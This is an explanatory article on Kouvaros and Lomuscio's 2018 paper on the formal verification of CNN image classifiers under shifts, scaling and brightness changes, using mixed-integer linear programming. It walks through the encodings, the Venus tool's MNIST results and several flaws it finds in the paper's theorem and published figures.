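# Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2018 paper on the formal verification of CNN-based perception systems

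## What the paper set out to prove

*Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* is a computer science paper that Panagiotis Kouvaros and Alessio Lomuscio posted in November 2018, when both worked at Imperial College London. It concerns image classifiers built from convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which a self-driving car might use to recognise road signs. Such a classifier may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it when it is slightly brighter, or when the object sits two pixels further to the left. Kouvaros and Lomuscio presented a method that takes one image and a range of such changes. Given enough computing time, the method either proves that the label stays the same across the whole range or finds a change within the range that alters the label.

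The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) partly funded the work through its Assured Autonomy research programme. When DARPA (2017) announced the programme, it explained why the usual ways of showing that a machine is safe don't work for a machine that learns. Engineers could drive an autonomous vehicle until they had enough data to compare its accident rate with that of human drivers, but this would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades. Simulation needs fewer trials but gives very little confidence about rare, disastrous events. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective bidders, the programme's manager, Neema (2017), cited a RAND Corporation estimate that physical testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. On another slide, he compared two braking systems. He marked the driver-operated system as one that engineers can assure is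 safe, and the automatic system, which relies on a vision sensor and a trained neural network, as one that they cannot.

In the vehicles Kouvaros and Lomuscio had in mind, a perception system turns sensor input into labels or estimates for the software that plans and steers. They wrote that methods existed for checking the planning and steering, but that "no existing technique can provide formal guarantees" about learned perception. A proof about the controller therefore guarantees little, since the controller acts on whatever labels it receives. They also expected certification to require formal methods, meaning mathematical proof about what a system can do, and pointed to avionics and its document DO-333/ED-216 as the precedent.

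That precedent is looser than it sounds, because aviation accepts proofs as evidence but does not demand them. DO-333 and ED-216 are the American and European names for a supplement on formal methods to the standards for aviation software. EUROCAE's *Formal Methods Supplement to ED-12C and ED-109A* (2012) exempts any applicant who plans no formal analysis, and Cofer and Miller, in the NASA report *DO-333 Case Studies*, describe the document as guidance for developers "wishing to use" such methods. The rules for learned components are still unfinished. EUROCAE's page for its working group *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* lists the group's machine-learning standard, ED-324, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The European regulator EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace concluded in 2023 that formal methods can assess the robustness of learned models, but that the tools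 need further development before they scale. Whether regulators will ever require proofs remains open. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, now at the company Safe Intelligence, have kept their view. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026), by Durand, Kouvaros and colleagues, opens with the premise that regulated industries need formal robustness guarantees for vision networks.

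### What the classifier computes

The network receives an image as an array of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across this array. At each position it multiplies each number under the kernel by the corresponding weight, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. Each unit of the layer therefore depends on only a small patch of the layer before it.

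For example, a two-by-two kernel might have weights 1 and −1 in both rows and a bias of −0.5. Over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right, with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2), the sum is 0.9 − 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.9. Over the mirror image of that patch, the sum is −1.9. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), then replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so the output is 0.9 for an edge that runs from bright to dark and 0 for the opposite edge. Max-pooling then shrinks the result by keeping only the largest value in each small block, so a block with the values 0.9, 0, 0.3 and 0 becomes 0.9.

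One or more such layers are followed by a fully connected layer, in which each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The last layer has one unit per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. Verification treats the weights and biases learned in training as fixed.

Every step here is either linear or a choice between linear pieces. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, define piecewise linear networks as those whose inputs divide into flat-sided regions, on each of which the whole network is one linear function. This makes exact reasoning about them possible but computationally demanding, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

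### Proof as opposed to testing

Researchers tried to verify neural networks in the early 2000s, mostly for avionics. According to *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, a 2018 survey by Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, interest revived after papers in 2014 and 2015 showed that minimal changes to a correctly classified input can make even the best networks misclassify it. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In an image, the change may be too small for a person to see.

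Testing cannot rule such inputs out. Bunel and colleagues quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on the point: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A small grey image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them, and if each pixel could take only two values there would still be about 10^236 variants to try. Verification replaces the trying with a proof. Given a network f, a set C of inputs and a property P, the task is to show that

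for every x in C, P(f(x)) holds.

A verifier usually checks a property by looking for a counterexample. It writes down the conditions a counterexample must meet (the input lies in C, each layer follows from the one before, the output violates P) and uses a solver to check whether they can all be met at once. If they can't, the property holds for every input in C, including those nobody has tested.

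*E-Globe* (2026) defines a complete verifier as one that settles every case, with either a certificate or a counterexample, whereas an incomplete verifier leaves some cases undecided. Incompleteness usually comes from over-approximation, in which the verifier works with a set that contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. Suppose that a pixel x lies between 0 and 1 and a network computes x − x, which is always 0. A verifier that tracks only ranges does not record that both terms are the same pixel, so it computes an output range of −1 to 1. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5, and an alarm about an output of 0.8 corresponds to no real image. Any proofs it does find are still valid. Exact methods raise no such false alarms, but *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains that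 they scale so poorly that they cannot handle large networks.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio required their method to be complete, meaning that it must find a misclassification if any exists within the range, "up to computational power". They use a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a set of linear constraints over variables, some of which must be whole numbers. Here the whole-number variables are 0 or 1 and indicate which linear piece of each ReLU and max-pooling block is active.

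Others had already developed related verification methods. Reluplex, a solver from 2017, searches for a counterexample by repairing violated constraints step by step. As Bunel and colleagues describe it, when Reluplex has had to repair the same ReLU too often, it splits the problem into one case for each side of the kink. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, used one 0/1 variable per ReLU and left the case splitting to a commercial MILP solver. They proved that a network can produce an output in a given set exactly when the program has a solution, and handled more than 500 ReLUs, though only in fully connected networks. *AI2*, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), addressed local robustness, which requires all inputs near a given one to get the same label. Its method used over-approximation and could prove robustness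 automatically for realistic convolutional networks. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that no technique offered formal guarantees for learned perception, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio discuss AI2 in their review of earlier work. Their narrower claim is easier to defend. AI2 covered regions of pixel changes and gave up completeness for speed, and the one earlier tool they knew of for image transformations relied, in their description, on heuristic search. Kouvaros and Lomuscio set out to supply a complete method for transformations by extending Lomuscio and Maganti's MILP to CNNs.

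### Two definitions of robustness

Nobody can formally define what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian. Researchers who verify image classifiers therefore check a weaker property, that the label stays the same when the image changes in ways that should not matter. They disagree about which changes to include.

Most work before the paper used a distance. In the L-infinity norm, the distance between two images x and x′, written ‖x′ − x‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel. Norm-ball robustness at x with radius δ is the property that

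for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ, CNN(x′) = CNN(x).

Each pixel may change by up to δ in either direction, independently of the others, and no combination of these changes alters the label. The set of images within δ of the original is the norm ball.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio replaced the ball by a transformation T with adjustable parameters. For a shift the parameters are the number of pixels sideways and the number up or down. For a photometric transformation, which turns each pixel value p into μp + ν, they are the contrast factor μ and the brightness offset ν. Write T[d](x) for the image x after the transformation with parameters d, and D for the range of parameters under study. The classifier has local transformational robustness at x, for T and D, if

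for every d in D, CNN(T[d](x)) = CNN(x).

The property is "local" because it concerns one given image, so a proof for one photograph of a stop sign does not cover another photograph. Kouvaros and Lomuscio did not define a global version because their method could not check it. The property also doesn't require the label to be right, so a classifier that labels a 7 as a 1 at every brightness in the range still satisfies it.

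Whether the property is reasonable depends on the choice of D. Kouvaros and Lomuscio justify it by saying that a classifier should give one label to any two images that "human perception finds indistinguishable". They mean images that show the same thing, since the literal wording would exclude a bright and a dim version of one photograph, which anyone can tell apart. If the change is large enough, the two images no longer show the same thing. A digit shifted far enough leaves the frame, and a contrast factor of zero with no offset turns every picture black. The person who sets D decides where the label should stop holding, and the verifier cannot check that decision.

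### Why a norm ball cannot do the same work

Kouvaros and Lomuscio use an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to argue against enlarging the ball to contain the shifted and brightened images. A brightened copy of one digit lies at an L-infinity distance of 17.16 from the original, and a copy with random noise lies at 16.02. They write that the brightened copy should clearly keep its label, but that this is less clear for the noisy one. Any ball around the original that contains the brightened copy also contains the noisy one, so verification with that ball would require both copies to keep the label, which is a stricter requirement than anyone intended.

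The two distances are odd, though the argument doesn't depend on them. The brightness offsets in the paper's experiments range from 0.01 to 0.7, which suggests pixel values between 0 and 1, and on that scale no L-infinity distance can exceed 1. Kouvaros and Lomuscio give no scale for the example. The figures would make sense as Euclidean distances, since raising all 784 pixels of a digit by about 0.61 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 17.16, but this is a guess.

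One half of the claim has a short proof. Let R be the largest L-infinity distance between the image x and any transformed copy T[d](x), with d in D. All the copies then lie in the ball of radius R around x. If the classifier gives one label to that whole ball, it gives that label to every copy, so norm-ball robustness at radius R implies local transformational robustness.

The converse is false, because a classifier can be robust to brightening without being robust to every change within a ball that contains the brightened images. Consider a classifier that labels a two-pixel image "left" if the left pixel is brighter and "right" otherwise. For the image (0.6, 0.2), adding the same amount, up to 0.4, to both pixels doesn't change which is brighter, so the classifier is robust to this brightening. But the ball that contains all the brightened copies has radius 0.4, and it also contains (0.3,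 0.5), which the classifier labels "right". The classifier is robust within a ball of radius 0.1, but that ball leaves out most of the brightened copies, and no other radius makes the two properties agree.

How far the ball overshoots depends on the transformation. For slight brightening, the excess may be tolerable. For an offset of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the ball is useless, because a uniform mid-grey image lies within 0.5 of every image. That grey image would be in the balls of two digits with different labels, and a classifier can give it only one label, so every classifier must fail for at least one of the digits. Yet a classifier that first subtracted the average brightness would withstand the brightening itself, provided that no pixel value were cut off at the top of the scale. Shifts are worse, because moving a white stroke on a black background by one pixel changes some pixel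 at its edge from 0 to 1. The ball then needs radius 1 and contains every possible image, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label could pass.

Norm balls still suit the purpose for which researchers adopted them, which is to model small pixel changes of any pattern, including those an attacker might choose. A classifier may give an image the same label under every shift in D and still change that label when faint noise is added, because noise is not a shift. Over-approximation may also still be useful for transformations, since a verifier could start from a set that fits the shifted images more closely than a ball does. Kouvaros and Lomuscio object that even this set would include images that no transformation produces, so the verifier would report failures irrelevant to the question. Those failures would be false alarms, but a proof over the larger set would still cover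 every transformed image.

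## How image changes and the network become linear constraints

To avoid such false alarms, Kouvaros and Lomuscio aim to describe only the transformed images, not a larger set around them. They treat each transformation as an extra layer in front of the network. The original photograph enters as a list of fixed numbers, the transformation layers turn it into a shifted or brightened image, and the trained layers classify that image. They encode every layer as a group of linear constraints, and a solver searches for a counterexample that satisfies them all.

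The solver is Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Eight years later, *FocusBranch* (2026), a paper on attacks that alter only a few pixels, describes solving MILPs with Gurobi as the standard choice for complete verification.

### Brightness, contrast, shifts and scaling

Photometric changes are the simplest to encode. The contrast factor μ and the brightness offset ν become real variables, each with a lower and an upper bound, and a pixel with original value p gets the constraint

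x = μp + ν.

Since p is a known number, this is linear in μ and ν. For example, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.6μ + ν. The same two variables appear in the constraint for every pixel, so the solver cannot change pixels independently, as it could inside a norm ball.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio introduce a symbol for the maximum pixel value, but none of their constraints enforces it, so the formula can produce values above it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest settings in their widest test range (contrast 1.5, offset 0.7) raise a white pixel to 2.2, where a camera would record 1. A proof therefore covers the images the formula produces, which differ in bright areas from those a camera would record.

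Shifts need a different device, because a pixel's value does not change linearly as the image moves. The encoding has one 0/1 variable for each possible shift and requires exactly one of them to be 1. Suppose a row of three pixels has the values 0, 1 and 0.5 and may move by up to one place either way. The new middle pixel is

0·δ₋₁ + 1·δ₀ + 0.5·δ₁, with δ₋₁ + δ₀ + δ₁ = 1.

If δ₁ is 1, the middle pixel takes the value of its right-hand neighbour. The same three switches appear in the constraints for the other pixels, so every pixel in the row shifts by the same amount. In two dimensions, shifts of up to one pixel in each direction require nine switches, and shifts of up to nine pixels require 19 × 19 = 361.

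Scaling works the same way, with one switch for each whole-number factor. Subsampling by a factor of 2 replaces each two-by-two block with its average, so a block with the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 becomes one pixel of 0.5. Zooming by 2 copies each pixel into a two-by-two block. The published constraints don't define the value of a pixel whose source would lie outside the original frame. Read literally, the zoom constraint starts from the top-left corner, so if the frame keeps its size, a factor of 2 shows only the top-left quarter of the picture.

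Kouvaros and Lomuscio also allow several transformations in a row, and here their constraints are not yet linear. After a brightness change, a pixel is no longer a known number but a variable, and a shift then multiplies it by a switch. This is repairable. *Efficient and Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Methods for Training Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2021) linearises products of this kind for a different purpose, and notes that Gurobi also accepts them directly. For a pixel x between L and U and a switch δ, a new variable w equals their product when

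w ≤ Uδ, w ≥ Lδ, w ≤ x − L(1 − δ), w ≥ x − U(1 − δ).

With δ = 1 the last two constraints force w = x, and with δ = 0 the first two force w = 0. The number of products depends heavily on the order of the transformations. If the brightness change comes first, each of the 784 pixels is multiplied by each of the 361 switches, which makes 283,024 products. If the shift comes first, only μ is multiplied by the switches, which makes 361 products that all the pixels share. Two contrast changes in a row would multiply two real variables, which this method can't handle, but one can merge them into a single change beforehand.

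### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

Real objects do not move by whole pixels, so image software usually handles fractional shifts by bilinear interpolation. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard formula, in which each new value is a weighted average of the four nearest original pixels, and closer pixels weigh more. If an edge between black (0) and white (1) moves sideways by half a pixel, the pixel at the edge becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

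Kouvaros and Lomuscio implemented an exact encoding of interpolation and found that it needed far too many 0/1 variables. They replaced it with a perturbation layer, which sits between the transformations and the network and lets every pixel move independently by up to a radius ρ:

−ρ ≤ x′ − x ≤ ρ.

This needs two inequalities per pixel and no switches. It also uses the norm ball again, this time around each transformed image instead of the original. If the balls are large enough to contain the interpolated images, a proof also covers fractional shifts. Kouvaros and Lomuscio write that a radius "equal to the variance of the image" is large enough.

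They give no proof of this, and a calculation that is not in their paper shows that it is false in general. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25, reached when half are 0 and half are 1. In an image with only black and white pixels, a half-pixel shift makes the pixels along a vertical edge 0.5, while any whole-pixel shift leaves every pixel at 0 or 1. The two shifted images therefore differ by 0.5 at the edge, which is more than a radius of 0.25 covers.

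The error is larger for diagonal shifts. A single white pixel that moves half a pixel across and half a pixel down spreads over four pixels of 0.25 each, so the nearest whole-pixel shift is off by 0.75. Covering that error would take a radius of 0.75, but even 0.5 is too large, because every ball then contains the uniform grey image described earlier. Smooth images need a much smaller radius. For sharp ones, such as white digits on black, the layer either misses some fractional shifts or requires more robustness than any classifier can have. Kouvaros and Lomuscio do not report the radius they used in their experiments.

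### ReLU and max-pooling

Once the image has passed these layers, the rest of the program describes the trained network. Convolutions and weighted sums are already linear. For a ReLU with input z and output y, Kouvaros and Lomuscio use the same big-M constraints as Lomuscio and Maganti:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + Mδ, y ≤ M(1 − δ).

Here δ is 0 or 1 and M is a large constant. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z forces y = z. If δ = 1, the fourth becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0. The solver can try either value of δ, but only the correct one satisfies all the constraints. For the edge detector described earlier, z was 0.9 over one patch and −1.9 over its mirror image. With z = 0.9, δ must be 0, because δ = 1 would require y to be at most 0 and at least 0.9. With z = −1.9, δ must be 1, because δ = 0 would require y to be at most −1.9 and at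 least 0.

M only has to be "sufficiently large". If it is too small, the program can exclude real images. With M = 1 and z = −1.9, for example, δ = 1 gives y ≤ −0.9, which contradicts y ≥ 0, and δ = 0 doesn't work either. If the excluded image was the only counterexample, the verifier would report an incorrect proof. An M larger than necessary is safe in theory but slows the solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, instead calculated a lower and an upper bound on z for every unit, given the images under study. A unit whose bounds are both positive or both negative needs no switch, because the bounds already determine which piece applies. When they replaced the two bounds with one symmetric M on a digit classifier, the average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598.

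Max-pooling is the one place where Kouvaros and Lomuscio claim a more compact encoding than their predecessors. The output y must equal the largest input in a group. It is easy to require that y be at least as large as every input, but the program must also stop y from going higher, so some input has to act as a ceiling. Bunel and colleagues used one 0/1 variable per input to pick it. Kouvaros and Lomuscio number the inputs in binary and let the switches spell out the number of the chosen one, so a group of n inputs needs only log₂ n switches, rounded up. For four inputs, their example reads:

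y ≥ x₁, y ≥ x₂, y ≥ x₃, y ≥ x₄
y ≤ x₁ + M(δ₁ + δ₂)
y ≤ x₂ + M(1 − δ₁ + δ₂)
y ≤ x₃ + M(δ₁ + 1 − δ₂)
y ≤ x₄ + M(1 − δ₁ + 1 − δ₂)

The bracket after each M is the number of digits in which the switches differ from that input's index. It is zero for exactly one input, whose value becomes the upper bound on y. Let the inputs be 3, 7, 2 and 5, with M = 10. If δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0, the four upper bounds are 13, 7, 22 and 15, so y ≤ 7. Since y ≥ 7 also holds, y = 7. The other settings of the switches give upper bounds of 3, 2 or 5, all of which contradict y ≥ 7.

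A two-by-two group thus needs two switches instead of four, and a three-by-three group needs four instead of nine, plus constraints that forbid the seven unused binary numbers. Fewer switches don't guarantee a faster search, though. A MILP solver first lets the switches take fractional values, which gives an easier problem, and it can discard whole families of cases if even the easier problem has no solution. If all four inputs are 0 and both switches are at one half, the binary encoding lets y rise to M. With one switch per input, each at a quarter, y can rise only to 0.75M. The compact version is therefore looser at this stage, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio report no comparison of running times. In the same month, Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) addressed this looseness in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, deriving encodings of ReLU and max-pooling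 that are strictly tighter than earlier ones and substantially shorten solving times on image classifiers. The older scheme is still used, for example in *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025), which has one selection variable for each position in the group.

### The last constraint and the theorem

The remaining constraints encode the change of label by requiring some class other than the original to score at least as high as the original. The program does not need to compute the label itself. It uses the binary trick again to choose the other class. With ten digits, four binary variables give sixteen numbers, and further constraints exclude the original label and the six numbers that don't represent a digit, which leaves nine possible classes.

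Theorem 1 of Kouvaros and Lomuscio states that the network is locally transformationally robust for a given image and transformation if and only if this program has no solution. Any solution includes the shift or the brightness, and transforming the image by that amount produces a counterexample. Conversely, running the network on a counterexample produces intermediate values that satisfy all the constraints. The program has nothing to maximise or minimise, so the solver can stop at the first solution.

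### A query worked by hand

An invented network with two pixels is small enough to check on paper. The image is x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.6, and the two class scores are

A = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.7).

For the original image, A is 0.4 and B is 0.1, so the label is A. The program checks whether the label stays A for every added brightness ν between 0 and 0.1. Its constraints are x₁ = 0.2 + ν, x₂ = 0.6 + ν, 0 ≤ ν ≤ 0.1, the four big-M constraints for each ReLU, and A ≤ B.

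Brightness cancels out of x₂ − x₁, so the input to the first ReLU is always 0.4. The input to the second is 0.1 + 2ν, which is never negative. Both switches must therefore be 0, and the constraint A ≤ B becomes 0.4 ≤ 0.1 + 2ν, or ν ≥ 0.15. But ν is at most 0.1, so B never exceeds 0.3 and the program has no solution. This proves the label safe for all of the infinitely many brightness values in the range.

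If the range extends to 0.2, solutions appear from ν = 0.15 upwards. At ν = 0.2 the image is (0.4, 0.8) and B scores 0.5 against 0.4 for A, so the label changes.

With the first range and an added perturbation layer with ρ = 0.06, the solver may brighten the image by 0.1, to (0.3, 0.7), then raise the first pixel to 0.36 and lower the second to 0.64. A falls to 0.28 and B stays at 0.30. The program has a solution, so the verifier reports a failure. But the two pixels now differ by 0.28, and adding the same brightness to both would keep their difference at 0.4, so the reported image lies outside the set that the query was about.

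### Where completeness gives way

The last step of that query contradicts Theorem 1 as stated. The following checks of the theorem are not in the paper, but anyone can repeat them from its constraints. Kouvaros and Lomuscio include the perturbation layer when they construct the program, but their proof leaves it out and feeds the transformation straight into the network. The proof holds when ρ = 0. When ρ is positive, the network is still robust if the program has no solution, but it may also be robust if there is one. The verifier then works with an over-approximation, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio had criticised in earlier methods. Applying the reported shift or brightness to the original image and running the network on the result can confirm a real failure. An unchanged label doesn't prove that the network is robust, since another setting might still change it.

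A smaller flaw is that the theorem counts ties as failures. In the two-pixel example, both classes score exactly 0.4 at ν = 0.15, so the program has a solution for the range from 0 to 0.15. By the theorem, the network is then not robust, even though a classifier that breaks ties in favour of A keeps its label throughout. Tjeng and colleagues used a strict inequality for the failure condition, which can pass a network even if its classifier might break a tie the wrong way. Counting ties as failures is safer, and exact ties should be rare in a trained network.

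Rounding is harder to dismiss, because the theorem assumes exact arithmetic, while Gurobi calculates with rounded numbers and accepts small violations of the constraints. By default it treats a switch as 0 if its value is within 0.00001 of 0. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, a page of the solver's manual, warns that big-M constraints magnify this error, so that with M at one million, a switch of 0.0000099999 counts as 0 but still lets a variable that should be 0 reach 9.999. In the ReLU constraints, the same error would let a unit's output exceed its true value by almost ten. Running the network on the image would expose a false counterexample that arises this way, but a false proof provides no image to test. Lomuscio and Maganti had warned that rounding could make an unsafe network look safe, and they added small tolerance terms to each layer to prevent this. The constraints that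 Kouvaros and Lomuscio published contain no such terms.

### Running the network on every shifted image

Without the perturbation layer, shifts and scaling don't need a solver, because their ranges are finite. The largest shift range in the paper produces 361 images, and the largest scaling range produces ten. Running the network on each image and checking the labels settles the property completely, with no M to choose, and works for networks of any size or type.

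Pei, Cao and colleagues had already presented VeriVis, a tool built on this idea, in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017). They observed that digital images have whole-number coordinates and pixel values from 0 to 255, so even a continuous range of changes yields a limited number of distinct images. Brightness needs at most 511 offsets, from −255 to 255, and contrast at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 factors. Rotating an image of 299 by 299 pixels by up to two degrees either way needs 95,496 angles. VeriVis ran the network on all of these images and confirmed that the property held for an average of 31.7% of the test images. This is the earlier tool that Kouvaros and Lomuscio, who had no access to it, took to be heuristic and called "necessarily incomplete", although the method that Pei and colleagues set out is exhaustive for images with whole-number pixel values. Batten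 and colleagues, including Kouvaros and Lomuscio, later described it more accurately as evaluating the network at a finite number of transformations.

The MILP is worth the computation when the set of images is continuous. It can vary contrast and brightness together over real numbers, without first rounding the pixels to 256 levels. A perturbation radius of 0.002 would extend such a proof to the rounded images, since rounding moves a pixel by at most 1/510 of the scale. The MILP can also combine a choice of shift with a continuous change of brightness in a single query, although one could equally list the shifts and solve a smaller program for each. The perturbation layer is the clearest case for using the MILP, because it allows 784 pixels to vary independently around each of the 361 shifted digits, and those images can't all be listed.

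## What the verifier could check, from handwritten digits to a Boeing classifier

Kouvaros and Lomuscio implemented their encoding in a tool called Venus and reported results for one small network trained on MNIST. The network has 1,481 nodes, with a single convolutional layer of three 15-by-15 kernels, max-pooling over two-by-two blocks, and an output layer with one unit per digit. Each kernel fits into a 28-by-28 image in 14 × 14 positions, so the three kernels give the convolutional layer 588 ReLUs. The network labels 93% of MNIST digits correctly, whereas ordinary convolutional networks reach about 99%.

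For the test they chose 100 images that the network labels correctly and queried each one under twenty ranges, five for each kind of transformation. Venus had 200 seconds per query on a desktop computer with an Intel i7-7700 processor and 16 GB of memory. These are the published results:

| Transformation | Range | Images decided (of 100) | Average time (s) | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
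| Translation | up to 1 pixel | 5 | 48 | 0 |
| | up to 3 pixels | 63 | 15 | 0 |
| | up to 5 pixels | 87 | 26 | 0 |
| | up to 7 pixels | 90 | 22 | 0 |
| | up to 9 pixels | 90 | 20 | 0 |
| Subsampling | factors 2 to 3 | 97 | 2 | 0 |
| | 2 to 5 | 96 | 3 | 0 |
| | 2 to 7 | 95 | 2 | 0 |
| | 2 to 9 | 96 | 3 | 7 |
| | 2 to 11 | 93 | 1 | 0 |
| Zooming | factors 2 to 3 | 94 | 3 | 4 |
| | 2 to 5 | 90 | 1 | 7 |
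| | 2 to 7 | 97 | 4 | 2 |
| | 2 to 9 | 96 | 3 | 7 |
| | 2 to 11 | 96 | 3 | 7 |
| Photometric | offset 0.01 to 0.03, contrast 0.99 to 1.01 | 100 | 1.1 | 2 |
| | 0.01 to 0.05, 0.97 to 1.03 | 100 | 8.23 | 2 |
| | 0.01 to 0.07, 0.9 to 1.1 | 100 | 8.36 | 2 |
| | 0.1 to 0.5, 0.7 to 1.3 | 100 | 10.05 | 2 |
| | 0.1 to 0.7, 0.5 to 1.5 | 97 | 5.51 | 0 |

An image counts as decided if Venus returned either answer within the time limit. The average time covers only decided images, so queries that timed out do not raise it. The last column counts the images for which the solver showed that no counterexample exists.

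Kouvaros and Lomuscio give no totals, but the rows add up to 1,782 decided queries out of 2,000. Only 42 of these ended in a proof, none of them for translation. In the other 1,740, the solver reported a change of label. The experiment therefore shows that Venus can find failures quickly, but gives little evidence of how well it can prove their absence, which is the harder task and the one the paper was written for.

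### Why wider ranges were easier

For translations, Venus unexpectedly decided more images when the digit could move further, with 5 decided at a range of one pixel and 90 at nine. Kouvaros and Lomuscio attribute this to optimisations inside Gurobi that probably apply only in some cases, and add that a wider range enlarges the program only slightly.

A simpler explanation is that the solver stops at the first counterexample, and a wider range contains every counterexample in the narrower one and usually many more. To prove robustness, the solver must rule out every case. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues made the same point about norm balls in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis* (2020). A larger radius makes good bounds harder to calculate, but it also makes the query easier because the network is less likely to be robust. Their tool performed worst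 at radii between 0.05 and 0.07, where counterexamples were still scarce and the bounds were already loose. Gurobi's optimisations may also have contributed to the 2018 figures, but all 335 translation answers were counterexamples, as we would expect if the simpler explanation is right.

### Results that do not fit together

Venus's results for subsampling conflict. It proved 7 images robust to scale factors from 2 to 9, so those images must also be robust to factors from 2 to 3. But when Venus checked factors 2 to 3 separately, it found counterexamples for 97 images and left 3 undecided. Even if all 3 undecided images were among the 7 proved robust, the other 4 would have both a proof and a counterexample. The conflict is milder for zooming, where 7 images are robust up to factor 11 but only 2 are robust up to factor 7, with 3 undecided.

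Kouvaros and Lomuscio don't comment on this. Different perturbation radii or different images in each row would explain it, although they describe a single set of 100 images. It could also be a copying error or a false proof caused by rounding. Whatever the cause, at least one of the subsampling rows can't be accepted as reported.

The scaling results also don't support the conclusion that the network fails "even for small transformational changes". The smallest factor tested is 2, which halves the height and width of the digit. Zooming is more extreme. If the published constraint is read literally, a factor of 11 fills the frame with the three-by-three block of pixels in the top-left corner, which in an MNIST image is normally black. All 100 digits then become the same black picture, and the only ones that can pass are those already labelled with the class the network assigns to that picture,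 roughly ten if the classes are evenly represented. Venus found seven that passed, and more training could not have raised that number much.

In the narrowest photometric range, no pixel changes by more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and all pixels change by almost the same amount. Yet 98 of the 100 digits failed, the same number as in the fourth row, where the brightness range is twenty times as wide. Such fragility seems implausible in a network that correctly classifies 93% of handwritten digits despite the ordinary variation between them.

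The perturbation layer, which lets each pixel change independently, may be responsible. The recommended radius is the variance of the image, about 0.1 for a typical MNIST digit, which is more than twice the largest change in the narrowest photometric range. With such a radius, the query would mostly test resistance to noise. The one-pixel translation row also supports this explanation. Without the perturbation layer, that range contains just nine images, and choosing one of the nine shifts determines every value in the network. It is hard to see why 95 such queries would each run for 200 seconds without an answer. But this remains a guess, since the paper gives no radius. Kouvaros and Lomuscio also don't report running the network on the transformed digits to confirm the failures, which would have taken very little time.

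### Retraining on the failures

Kouvaros and Lomuscio also tried using the counterexamples to improve a network. They trained a CNN on the 60,000 MNIST training images, and its accuracy on transformed digits was 19%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. They then used Venus to generate more than 10,000 transformed images, added these to the training set and trained again. Accuracy on transformed digits rose to 26%.

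Kouvaros and Lomuscio took this as evidence that Venus can make networks more robust as well as check them. But they didn't compare it with retraining on 10,000 randomly transformed digits, which take almost no effort to produce. Adding shifted and brightened images to a training set is an old way of making a classifier tolerate such changes, and it may account for the whole gain here. They also don't report whether the retrained network still did as well on ordinary digits. It still labelled only 26% of the transformed ones correctly.

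### A faster search

Kouvaros and Lomuscio expected Venus to become less effective as the network grows, because every additional ReLU can add another switch, and tests with images of other sizes confirmed this. They left scalability for future work, and the version of Venus that Botoeva and colleagues presented in 2020 was largely an attempt to improve it.

Venus's main addition is dependency analysis. Suppose unit C's input is unit A's output minus unit B's output, and A's output lies between 0 and 2. If B is off, its output is 0, so C's input is also between 0 and 2 and C cannot be off. The solver can therefore skip every case in which B and C are both off, which is a quarter of all switch settings. Venus looks for such relations while Gurobi is searching and adds them as extra constraints. Each switch that Gurobi sets tightens the bounds on other units, which reveals relations that did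 not hold at the start.

The new version also calculated bounds for each unit, as Tjeng and colleagues had done, instead of using one large M for the whole network. It could split the input by halving the range of one input value and solving the two halves separately. On 100 MNIST images with a norm-ball radius of 0.05, the big-M encoding alone settled 98 queries in 13,555 seconds. With everything turned on, Venus settled all 100 in 5,953 seconds. An earlier tool that relied on plain MILP settled 95 in 26,907 seconds.

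Splitting contributed little to this, because an image has hundreds of input values and halving the range of one barely simplifies the problem. It worked well on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs. Without the perturbation layer, a query about contrast and brightness has only two unknowns, so splitting might have suited the 2018 property very well. Botoeva and colleagues did not try this. They tested fully connected networks, and for image classifiers they checked only norm balls, leaving transformational robustness to future work. Imperial College London's *Venus* page on the website of DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme lists the 2018 paper among its references but mentions only reachability and adversarial robustness as properties the tool can check.

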